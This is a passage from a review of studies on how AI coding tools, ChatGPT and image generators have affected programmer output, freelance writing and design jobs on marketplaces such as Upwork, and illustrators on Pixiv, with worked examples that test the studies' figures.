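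Sameness also matters more in pictures than in programs. Ten programmers can write nearly identical code for a login page without harming their employers, but if ten illustrators draw nearly identical covers, readers can't tell the books apart. Trials that count correct programs don't need to measure variety, so a large gain in coding speed can't show whether a similar gain in illustration would make the pictures more alike.

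Illustrators do not leave records comparable to those of programmers. Counting finished pictures treats a tiny magazine drawing and a novel's cover as equal, even though publishers pay very different fees for them. Drawing software could log hours, but much of an illustrator's work happens in sketchbooks and emails. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a trial of Copilot in which engineers at a large software organisation kept a daily diary about their productivity for three weeks, while the researchers collected logs of their coding from those weeks and the six before. Illustrators could keep a similar diary, but they would have to time their own work.

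METR's design could work for illustration because it needs neither tests nor logs. An illustrator would list her next 20 commissions, forecast the hours for each and flip a coin for each to decide whether she could use AI. She would then record the time up to delivery and the time spent on the client's changes, as METR's developers did with their reviewers. Recruitment would be the main difficulty. Many clients forbid AI, so their commissions would have to stay out of the trial. Illustrators who refuse to use AI would not join, and those who depend on it might not agree to work without it. The remaining illustrators would have no strong preference, and their results might not apply to anyone else.

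## Records of coding tools in everyday use

The largest Copilot trial tested a version from 2022–23, and METR's first trial followed only 16 developers. Usage logs, which tools and platforms keep automatically, cover far more people and newer tools. Most studies of coding logs use GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, where anyone can read the history of a public project. Developers decide for themselves whether to use AI, so selection bias is a constant problem and each study's reliability depends on its comparison group.

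### How much of the code AI writes

Developers rarely label AI-written code, so Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise it. They collected functions, small self-contained pieces of a program, that people wrote in 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Given one human-written and one AI-written function, the classifier correctly picks out the AI-written one about 96% of the time.

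*Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in 2026, covers 160,097 developers. Using data that ends in December 2024, it estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US and that this raised developers' quarterly output, measured by contributions to GitHub, by 3.6%. The estimate in the first draft was 2.4%. The study compares the same developers at different levels of AI use, which removes stable differences between people, but developers may also use more AI in quarters when they have more work.

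AI can write a large share of a developer's code while raising her output only slightly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose she used to write 100 units of code by hand and now produces 103.6, of which AI writes 29%. She writes about 74 units herself, so about 26 of the AI's 30 units replaced code she would have written by hand. She may have saved time, but GitHub doesn't record how long she worked.

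Experienced developers gained, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a Vienna research institute where some of the team work. In the company trials of Copilot, newer and more junior staff gained more. Juniors at a company get defined tasks and colleagues who check the result, whereas open-source contributors often have to find their own tasks, which may favour experience. This explanation is only a guess, and the randomised trials are better evidence of cause.

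Use of AI coding tools has grown a great deal since 2024. Coding agents often leave traces in a project, such as a configuration file or a credit as co-author. In April 2026, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched for these traces and found them in 26–33% of GitHub projects started before September 2025 and 72–76% of newer ones (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026). A single file is enough for a project to count, and many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, so the higher figure isn't typical of programming. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blogger's summary of a survey of 7,258 web developers, reports that the average share of code respondents credited to AI doubled in a year, from about 28% to 56%.

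AI companies report higher shares of AI-written code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites statements that AI generated over a quarter of Google's new code by October 2024 and 70% to 90% of Anthropic's by September 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

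OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. Staff choose which tasks to assign, so the 46% is not a share of all research work.

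Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

### From lines of code to finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, from lines of code to software releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because apparent non-users in the same year might be using AI privately. The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for people to use.

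| Weekly measure | Copilot's code completion, 2022 | Agents working alongside the developer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

These measures differ because each step adds a human decision. Line counts measure only the volume of text, and an agent can write 300 lines where 50 would do. A merged pull request means that someone accepted the change, and a release means that someone thought the whole program was ready. Commits also vary in size, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that those made with agents are larger than those people make alone. Developers seem aware of the problem. In JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), 66% of 24,534 developers doubted or weren't sure that current metrics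 reflected their real contribution.

The percentages are averages of each developer's own change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 40. Among the busiest quarter of developers, agents raised commits by 62%, which is a better guide to the effect on people who program for a living.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting the packaging tool Docker was followed by a 23% rise. Timing therefore can't explain most of the 109% rise, but a timing effect of similar size would matter much more for the 20% rise in releases.

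They attribute the shrinking gains to the fact that each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. For example, if a step depends equally on code and human effort, and the code grows by a factor A while the human effort stays the same, the step's output grows by a factor of (0.5 × A^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3). Twice the code gives 21% more output, and ten times the code gives just under 26%, which is also the limit for any amount of code. The equal split is invented for the example, but any split gives a ceiling.

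Demirer and colleagues looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, Google's store for browser extensions and the download site SourceForge. New apps became more common from mid-2025, sharply in two of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Noy and Zhang raised the idea that cheaper programming would massively increase demand for it, and these findings count against that. They are not conclusive, because companies pay programmers to build a great deal of software that never appears in a public store.

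### Cursor projects after the first two months

Counts of what developers add also don't measure the condition of the program they add it to. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) used Cursor's configuration files to identify 806 open-source projects that had adopted the tool, nearly all of them by March 2025. They used difference-in-differences to compare these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted Cursor, month by month from January 2024 to August 2025.

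Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second. The amount of new code rose severalfold at first, but both gains had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, warnings from software that scans code for possible faults rose by 30%. A score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42% according to the paper's results, though its discussion section gives 25%.

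He and colleagues then tested whether the messier code had caused the slowdown. More complexity in one month did predict less new code in the next, but they estimated that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel Cursor's effect. They think many developers lost interest after the early excitement. The warnings mostly reflected the projects' growth, and after the researchers adjusted for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher, so the evidence that AI-written code was harder to read is stronger than the evidence that it had more faults.

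The gains lasted at least 30 weeks in Demirer and colleagues' data but faded in the Cursor projects. The tools explain part of the difference, since most of the Cursor projects adopted the editor before agents became its default mode or soon after. The effect of Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, and a single file in a project shows only that somebody tried the editor. The fading gains are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the method could still be used to test whether their code becomes harder to maintain.

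### Accepted changes that don't work

Coding agents now submit their own pull requests, and GitHub records what happens to them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five companies' agents with matched human ones, dated December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reversed 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human work. Results varied between agents, so the Codex figure doesn't apply to agents in general. Developers may also give Codex simpler jobs, which are less likely to need reversing.

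A project's acceptance of a change is weaker evidence of quality than it appears. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, reran 30 accepted changes in which agents had tried to make slow software faster. Eighteen delivered the promised gain, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that nobody had tested. With only 30 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 77%, but even at 77%, nearly a quarter of accepted changes would not deliver the promised gain.

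Only 11% of the coding agents' speed fixes included a speed test. Accepted fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they touched than rejected fixes did (26% against 15%), which is another reason not to treat added lines as a measure of progress.

### Use and trust in developer surveys

The annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had about 49,000 respondents in 2025. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. The share who trusted it fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder, and most respondents spent more time than they had expected fixing AI-written code.

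Programmers can use AI tools more while trusting them less. They can run AI-written code to see whether it works, so they can use a tool they don't trust, and daily users see more of its mistakes. But distrust seems to be lower among the heaviest users. In a survey Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. This may be because people who distrust the tools use them less.

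Stack Overflow's 2026 results aren't fully comparable with earlier ones. Our World in Data notes that the survey question changed that year, from whether people use AI in their "development process" to whether they use AI tools or agents in their role at work. It also warns that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Agent use has still spread quickly. About 31% of developers used agents at least monthly in 2025, and 40% used them daily by April 2026, according to traeai, a site that appears to have reposted a later Stack Overflow survey.

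### Review, direction and repair

In the first years of Copilot, developers seem to have shifted their work towards coding. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studies maintainers of popular open-source projects. GitHub used a secret ranking to decide which of them got free access to Copilot. Those just inside the cutoff should resemble those just outside it, so comparing them works almost like a randomised trial. From July 2022 to July 2024, coding's share of recorded activity was 5.4 percentage points higher among eligible developers, and the share for project management, such as handling bug reports and reviewing other people's changes, was 10 points lower. These are shares of actions on public projects, not of hours worked.

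The 10-point drop in the average share of project management is hard to believe, because free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 points. If only those 6 in every 100 changed how they worked, each would have had to cut project management by more than 160 points, which is impossible because a share can't fall by more than 100 points. Colleagues on the same projects may have been affected too, or the two groups may have differed in some other way. Some decrease is plausible, because a developer who can ask Copilot needs less help from other people.

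Agents probably shift developers' work toward review. Developers using early Copilot checked the code as they wrote it, but an agent produces a finished change that somebody still has to read. Kraishan found that pull requests from Copilot's agent received the most human reviews and requests for changes, while Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours. Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review work instead of writing code line by line.

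This shift may not protect illustrators and writers in the same way. A salaried programmer who moves from drafting to reviewing keeps her pay, but when a magazine generates its own pictures, the art director reviews them and the illustrator may have no part in the work. Pictures also pass through fewer steps than programs. A café owner can generate a menu drawing and print it the same afternoon, so review would reduce the gain much less than in software. A novel's cover is closer to a software release, because the author, editor and sales team may all have to approve it.

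## Contracts and earnings on freelance marketplaces

Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork record what clients asked for, whom they hired and how much they spent. Unlike programmers' usage logs, these records include pay, and they cover writers, translators and designers as well as programmers. Most studies of them use difference-in-differences, comparing work that generative tools can do with work they can't, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

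### Why the effects appear early

Clients on Upwork post a job with a description and the skills it needs, freelancers apply, and the client hires one or more for a fixed price or by the hour. Most of the jobs are small. A company can't easily dismiss a salaried copywriter when ChatGPT can write passable product descriptions, because she also goes to meetings and answers emails, but a client who buys descriptions one at a time can stop posting jobs. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, chose to study Upwork partly for this reason. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary of the same research, adds that ordinary employment statistics may miss early effects because employment contracts are rigid.

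Freelancers' profiles also show their hourly rates, past jobs and ratings, so researchers can follow tens of thousands of people without depending on who answers a survey.

Marketplace work is not typical of creative work. In Hui and colleagues' sample, the average freelancer started a job every two to three months and earned about $200 a month, so most can't have been living on this income alone. An illustrator who licenses pictures to publishers through an agent doesn't appear in the records.

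### Job posts after ChatGPT

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that posts for writing and coding jobs prone to automation fell by 21% compared with posts for jobs that rely on manual skills. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that the sample was 1.4 million posts from a large marketplace.

When posts fall 21% relative to other work, the actual number of posts may have changed by a different amount. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) give enough detail in *Winners and losers of generative AI* to show the difference. They sorted over 3 million posts into 116 groups by the skills required, then labelled the groups with help from GPT-4o. Twelve groups were substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. Another 59 were complementary, meaning that the model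 could at least halve an expert's time but a non-expert would still do the job badly. The remaining 45 were largely unaffected.

After ChatGPT came out, job posts for unaffected work rose by 17%, and posts for substitutable work such as writing and translation fell by 24% relative to posts for unaffected work. Writers and translators therefore saw about 11% fewer posts than before (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues put the fall at 7% because they subtracted 17 from 24.

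Relative to unaffected work, job posts fell by 59% for "about us" pages, 52% for property descriptions and 20% for blogs, but did not fall significantly for fiction, editing or explainer video scripts. The fall was clear only for jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports a 20–50% fall, a range that comes from separate groups within this one study.

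Demand for complementary work as a whole did not change significantly relative to unaffected work. Only a few specialisms gained, such as chatbot development, where posts nearly tripled, and machine learning, where they rose by about a quarter. Posts seeking beginners in complementary fields fell by about 15%, while those seeking more experienced people barely changed, so experience seems to have protected people in these fields.

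The fall for beginners seems to conflict with the randomised trials, in which weaker workers usually gained most from the tools. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that beginners inside companies now do more with AI, so the companies hire fewer beginners from outside. The trials can't show this effect because their participants don't make hiring decisions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found a similar fall in job posts for work close to what language models do. They report 22% on a logarithmic scale, which converts to about 20%. Bids fell by less, so each remaining job attracted about 15% more bids.

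Liu and colleagues also compared programming with the other exposed work, which included writing. Job posts fell by about the same proportion in both, but bids fell by about 8% in programming and 21% in the other work. New registrations didn't explain the difference, so they conclude that existing freelancers had moved into programming with ChatGPT's help. Highly rated freelancers moved the most.

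Freelancers who had depended on exposed work and stayed in it lost about a fifth of their monthly earnings, compared with people in less exposed work. Those who moved towards programming had no significant loss. This doesn't prove that moving helped, because people who can pick up programming within months might have done better than average anyway.

### What freelancers lost

Job posts don't show what happened to individual freelancers. Hui and colleagues compared writers, proofreaders and copyeditors on Upwork with people in less affected occupations, such as data entry and video editing. They report that after ChatGPT came out, the first group got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less.

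These percentages probably understate the loss. Most freelancers have no new job in a given month, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Hui and colleagues used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is defined at zero. With so many zeros, though, the results don't translate directly into percentages.

Other results from Hui and colleagues imply a bigger fall. About 18% of freelancers got work in a given month, and for writers this share fell by 1.2 percentage points. That is a relative drop of about 7%, though the researchers describe it as roughly 10%. Writers who did get work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these figures imply that the number of jobs fell by roughly 11% to 14%. The estimated 5.2% loss of income also depends on the unit of currency, since the same formula would have given about 11% if the researchers had recorded earnings in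 cents instead of dollars.

| Study | Exposed work | Comparison work | Data | Result relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing and coding open to automation | Jobs that rely on manual skills | 1.4 million posts, July 2021 to July 2023 | 21% fewer posts |
| Teutloff and colleagues | 12 substitutable skill groups, mostly writing and translation | 45 unaffected groups | Over 3 million posts, January 2021 to September 2023 | 24% fewer posts |
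| Liu and colleagues | Skills close to what language models do | Skills further from it | 1.6 million jobs, September 2021 to August 2023 | About 20% fewer posts |
| Hui and colleagues | Writing, proofreading and copyediting | Less affected occupations | About 80,000 freelancers, January 2022 to April 2023 | 2% fewer jobs as reported, about 11–14% by the calculation above |

The four studies therefore agree more than their headline figures suggest. Hui and colleagues' data also end only five months after ChatGPT's release, and losses were still growing over that period.

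Writers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost more jobs and income than those without it. Brookings presents this as a firm finding, but Hui and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which is fairer. Freelancers who rarely get work have little to lose, so busier freelancers can show bigger losses even if clients treat everyone alike. The badge data also come only from April 2023, after some freelancers may have gained or lost the badge.

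### Designers and illustrators

The evidence on image work is thinner and less consistent. Demirci and colleagues found that job posts for image creation fell by 17% after the image generators came out. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers in design, image editing and art with people in less affected occupations, and found 2.1% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower income. The same recalculation as for writers gives about 8% fewer jobs. Hui and colleagues counted from April 2022, about three months before Midjourney's release, which probably makes the measured declines smaller.

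Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on image-related work and suggest that image generators lacked the general abilities needed to affect the market. That may have been true of the early versions, but their data stop in August 2023. Teutloff and colleagues studied only ChatGPT's effects, so most graphic design and illustration fell into their unaffected group.

None of these results separates illustration from logo design or photo editing. A client who wants a simple logo may be satisfied with a generated one, but an author commissioning a 32-page picture book needs the same character to look right on every page. The 17% decline is therefore fair evidence that image generators reduced demand for picture work in general, but weak evidence about any particular kind of picture work.

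### Fewer jobs at higher average pay

The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* reports that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and offered higher pay. This is compatible with the fall in posts, because average pay can rise when low-paying jobs disappear, even if no client pays more.

Suppose clients post 100 writing jobs a month, 60 simple ones at $50 and 40 complex ones at $300. The average job pays $150. ChatGPT then replaces freelancers on 20 of the simple jobs and one of the complex ones.

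| | Simple jobs at $50 | Complex jobs at $300 | All jobs | Average pay | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 100 | $150 | $15,000 |
| After | 40 | 39 | 79 | $173 | $13,700 |

Posts fall by 21% and average pay rises by about 16%, but writers as a group earn 9% less. Writers who did the simple jobs lose a third of their market, while those who did the complex ones keep nearly all of theirs at the old rates, unless people who have lost simple jobs start competing for them. Teutloff and colleagues found 22% more applicants per post in substitutable work but no sign that the total number of applicants had grown, which suggests that the same people were competing for fewer jobs.

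The other studies don't confirm that pay per job rose. Teutloff and colleagues describe clients' budgets as unchanged, but they estimate that budgets for substitutable work fell 12% relative to unaffected work, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 1% rise. In Liu and colleagues' data, the total value of completed contracts fell by more than the number of posts. The studies cover different marketplaces and sort jobs differently, so average pay may have risen in one place and fallen in another. The evidence that the number of jobs fell is much stronger than the evidence for any change in pay per job.

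### Whether a good record still wins work

All four studies rely on data from 2023 or earlier, but Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026, a period in which models became much better and the use of agents spread. They asked whether clients still choose freelancers for their skill and reputation or increasingly choose by price, a shift economists call commoditisation. If AI makes everyone's work more alike, clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong record.

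Siddiq and Zhang divided each freelancer's profile into four parts:

- self-presentation, which includes the title, description and skill tags
- credentials, meaning education, employment and portfolio
- reputation, meaning past contracts, ratings, comments and badges
- price, meaning the hourly rate on the profile

They converted the text into numbers that reflect its meaning. For each quarter, they then fitted a formula that uses the four parts to predict how many contracts each freelancer won. The formula explains about a third of the variation between freelancers.

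The researchers then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the parts of the formula. This is difficult because the parts overlap; for instance, a freelancer with excellent ratings usually charges more. A Shapley value averages how much a part changes the prediction over every order in which the parts could enter the formula.

In a simplified example, the formula uses only reputation and price. The average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter. For one freelancer, the formula predicts 3 contracts from her reputation alone, 2.4 from her price alone and 3.2 from both. Reputation adds 1 if it enters first and 0.8 if it enters after price, so its credit is the average, 0.9. Price adds 0.4 if it enters first and 0.2 if it enters second, so its credit is 0.3. The credits add up to 1.2, the gap between her prediction and the average freelancer's 2 contracts. With four parts, Siddiq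 and Zhang had to fit 16 versions of the formula for every quarter.

After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the most exposed job category, fell by about 7% relative to an unexposed category. The credits for self-presentation, credentials and reputation fell by 2.8%, 2.4% and 2.9%, or 7.8% together, and the credit for price rose by 1.1%. The changes grew over time. In the last year of the data, contracts were down 9.6%, the three skill-related credits were down 10.1% together, and the credit for price was up 1.8%.

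These percentages refer to contracts. The skill-related parts of an exposed freelancer's profile now predict 7.8% fewer contracts than before, relative to an unexposed freelancer's. This does not mean that clients care 7.8% less about skill. The four credits must add up to predicted demand, so the total has to fall when clients hire fewer translators. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this, but argue that the informative result is how the fall divides among the parts, and that price moved in the opposite direction.

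But the formula itself may also produce part of this division. It has no separate entry for a freelancer's occupation, so occupation can affect the result only through the rest of the profile. A translator's title, degree and past contracts all mention translation, while her hourly rate is a poor guide to what she does. If clients hire fewer translators, the three skill-related parts will therefore account for most of the fall, even if a client choosing between two translators values experience as much as ever. This could explain why the three parts fell by such similar amounts. It explains the rise in the credit for price less easily, but that rise is small, and the credit was already shifting slightly before ChatGPT came out.

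Siddiq and Zhang's comparison of stronger and weaker freelancers is better evidence. They split freelancers into two halves by how much the skill-related parts of their profiles had raised predicted demand before ChatGPT. The stronger half won more contracts, but its lead shrank by about 6% more in the category most exposed to generative AI than in an unexposed one. In the last year of the data, that difference was about 10%. Demand also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones, by about 8% in the last year, but the shift over the whole period was not statistically significant.

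These results are less certain than a sample of 49,610 people suggests, because exposure differs between 102 job categories, not between individuals. A few categories that did badly for other reasons could produce the same pattern. To check this, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times. Even for the last year, 17% of the shuffles produced a change in the stronger half's lead at least as large as the real one, and 12% produced a price shift at least as large, but only 0.5% did both.

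There is therefore suggestive but not conclusive evidence that a good record now wins less extra work in exposed fields. This fits Hui and colleagues' findings about top-rated writers and what a few of the freelancers Hasan interviewed said about price pressure.

### Profiles from 2026

Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026, so their formula may predict a writer's 2021 contracts from a description she wrote years later. Reputation is an exception, because they rebuilt it for each quarter from earlier contracts. The hourly rates are also from 2026, but this probably matters little. They correlate at 0.85 with what the same people charged per hour before ChatGPT, and rates vary far more between people than over time for one person.

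Job categories are a bigger concern because each freelancer has only one for the whole period. A copywriter who had retrained as a project manager by 2026 counts as a project manager throughout, so the copywriting work she lost appears in a category with almost no exposure to generative tools. Siddiq and Zhang reasonably argue that such moves would make the measured effect too small.

Freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026 are missing from the data. Suppose that 100 writers each win 10 contracts a year. Ten of them lose all their work and close their accounts, and the other 90 each lose 5% of their contracts. A study that covers only the 90 will report a 5% loss, although contracts across all 100 writers have fallen by 14.5%, from 1,000 to 855. Hui and colleagues' data have the same gap, but only for accounts closed in the few months up to April 2023. The studies that count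 job posts avoid the problem, because a post stays in the record even if freelancers close their accounts.

### Comparison groups that AI also reaches

Siddiq and Zhang's exposure scores measure how much a text model alone could speed up a job. Translation scores 0.8 and copywriting 0.615, but illustration scores 0.05 and graphic design 0. This puts designers and illustrators in the group supposedly unaffected by AI, although Demirci and colleagues found a large fall in their work. Most software development also scores only about 0.05, despite what coding agents can now do.

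Including designers in the comparison group makes the losses of writers and translators look smaller than they were. Demirci and colleagues' estimates give an idea of the size of the error. Writing and coding posts fell by 21% and image posts by 17%, both relative to manual work, so comparing writers and programmers directly with designers would show a loss of only about 5% (0.79 ÷ 0.83). Siddiq and Zhang's error should be smaller because their comparison group contains many other occupations, but it probably grew as the tools improved. Their results also don't show whether an illustrator's reputation still helps her get work.

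Teutloff and colleagues repeated their analysis without the skill groups that involve graphic design, and the results hardly changed. A weakness of Liu and colleagues' study is that it classed 917 of its 1,083 groups of jobs as exposed, which left only 166 for comparison, and ChatGPT may have affected some of those as well.

### The end of the pandemic boom

Remote freelancing grew during the pandemic, so posts might have fallen afterwards even without ChatGPT. A decline across all kinds of work would cancel out in the comparison, and Teutloff and colleagues found no such decline, since posts for unaffected work kept rising.

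A slump limited to writing work would be harder to rule out. Companies may have ordered unusually many blog posts during the boom, then cut their marketing budgets in the winter when ChatGPT came out. Before then, exposed and unexposed work had moved roughly in parallel. Liu and colleagues also tested a false release date of November 2021, and Teutloff and colleagues tested one of May 2022. Neither team found an effect. But neither the parallel trends nor the false dates could reveal a separate change that began at the same time as ChatGPT.

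The pattern of losses is more convincing evidence that generative tools caused them. Teutloff and colleagues found that translation from and into Western European languages, which language models handle best, lost more than translation involving Arabic or Hebrew. A general cut in marketing budgets wouldn't explain that difference. Hui and colleagues' results for picture work also support this explanation, because that work declined after the release of image generators, which came out months before ChatGPT.

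### Clients who go elsewhere

A client who stops posting jobs may have given the work to an employee who uses ChatGPT, which is a loss for freelancers. But the client may also have moved to another marketplace, or hired their usual writer directly to avoid fees. A writer hired directly loses no work, although the marketplace records one contract fewer. Established freelancers have more regular clients who could do this, which might explain part of the larger recorded losses among top-rated writers.

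Such moves could explain the results only if clients who buy writing left in greater numbers than other clients, at about the time ChatGPT came out. Teutloff and colleagues found that web traffic to the marketplace they studied stayed roughly constant, which is evidence against a general exodus. They couldn't rule out changes in the marketplace's fees or marketing that affected some kinds of work more than others.

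Marketplaces have their own reasons to describe demand as strong. Upwork took in more than $689 million from clients and freelancers in 2023, according to Hui and colleagues, and it needs both groups to keep using the site. If Upwork reports rising demand for freelancers, total demand may well have risen even if demand for writers fell. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, job posts rose overall while those for writing and translation fell. A large percentage rise in demand for a new skill such as chatbot development can also amount to few jobs, and most copywriters couldn't do them. Growth in total demand, or in demand for AI skills alone, therefore doesn't contradict the studies. Figures for each category that included closed accounts would be a better test, and Upwork could publish them.

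## Human output and audience attention on art and book platforms

Many illustrators and novelists publish their work and hope that viewers or readers will pay for it later. On the sites where they publish, they now compete with people who can use AI to produce pictures and books in much larger numbers. Researchers have used records from these sites to study how creators who don't use generative tools responded and whether they lost their audience.

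### Pixiv after NovelAI

Pixiv is the largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. On 3 October 2022, the writing tool NovelAI added an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. The generator gives a different result each time, even for the same prompt, so a character's shirt or guitar may change from one picture to the next, which spoils a comic but doesn't matter in a single illustration.

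Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study. They collected every post from April 2021 to March 2023, about 10.5 million, and compared roughly 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists who had been on the site before the launch. The two groups' uploads followed parallel trends before the launch. Afterwards, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'.

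Only 0.49% of these illustrators and 0.27% of comic artists posted mostly AI-generated pictures after the launch. These figures are minimums for AI use, because Pixiv's AI label doesn't cover pictures drawn by hand from an AI-generated rough sketch. Nearly 90% of the AI pictures came from illustrators who joined after the launch. Newcomers who used AI posted about 15 pictures a month each, while established illustrators averaged 1.6.

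The 10.1% estimate gives more weight to people who post a lot, so it doesn't describe a typical illustrator. Illustrators in the top 1% for output, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. Those in the bottom half, who had posted about one a month or fewer, increased theirs by 7%. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced illustrators used AI for sketches or details.

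The study probably misses some of the loss because illustrators who quit posting leave the data after their last picture instead of counting as posting nothing. If more illustrators than comic artists quit, the true fall was larger than 10.1%. Some comic artists also post many illustrations, so NovelAI may have affected part of the comparison group too.

Relative to comic artists of the same kind, uploads fell 14.3% for illustrators who linked to paid sites, such as the subscription service Patreon, in more than half of their posts, and 9.4% for other illustrators. Comic artists with paid links posted about 12% more after the launch, relative to other comic artists. The same estimates imply that illustrators with paid links kept up their uploads about 6% better than other illustrators did, so the larger fall does not show that people with money at stake cut back most. The 14.3% is right if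 illustrators with paid links would otherwise have increased their output as much as comic artists with paid links did. It is too high if something else encouraged comic artists with books to sell, such as the return of large comic fairs after the pandemic.

### Fewer bookmarks

Pixiv users bookmark a picture to save it to their own collection, and the site records the date of each bookmark. After the launch, human-made illustrations received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks a month than expected from the trend in comics, depending on the statistical model.

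Crowding could account for much of this fall. In the first few months after upload, human-made illustrations averaged about 75 bookmarks a month and AI-generated ones about 63. If viewers saved the same number of pictures as before, and 22 of every 100 new illustrations were AI-generated, the AI pictures would take about 19% of the bookmarks. Viewers switching from illustrations to comics could explain some of the remaining fall, since each switch lowers one group's bookmarks and raises the other's, exaggerating the gap. The two groups had also begun to diverge in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large comic fair in August 2022, although Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had also just become available.

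Illustrators could post less because they are angry at AI or afraid of it, even if AI pictures took no viewers from them. To separate this effect from competition, Kim and colleagues compared 56 franchises, such as Pokémon and the video game Genshin Impact, along with original work. For each, they divided the number of AI illustrations that newcomers posted per month after the launch by the number of illustrations that people posted per month before it. A score of 0.5 means one new AI illustration for every two illustrations that people used to post.

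Bookmarks fell much more in the franchises with high scores. A franchise scoring 0.5 would have lost about 45% more of its bookmarks than one scoring zero. The difference in uploads was only about 7%, and a link that strong would appear by chance about 7 or 8 times in 100 if AI pictures had no effect on uploads. The study is therefore good evidence that AI pictures took attention from illustrators drawing the same characters, but weaker evidence that this is why they posted less.

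Some illustrators moved away from competition with AI pictures. Pixiv users find pictures through tags, such as "black hair". The illustrators most exposed to AI competition had taken about 20% of their tags from those most common on AI pictures, and that share fell by almost three percentage points relative to other illustrators. Those whose franchises attracted the most AI pictures also began to draw a wider range of subjects, but only by about one extra franchise a month for every 15 illustrators. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether these changes brought back any bookmarks.

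The data cover only the six months after the launch. They end before May 2023, when Pixiv restricted bulk uploads of AI pictures and changed how viewers could filter them, so the later effect could have been different.

### DeviantArt and the use of art for training

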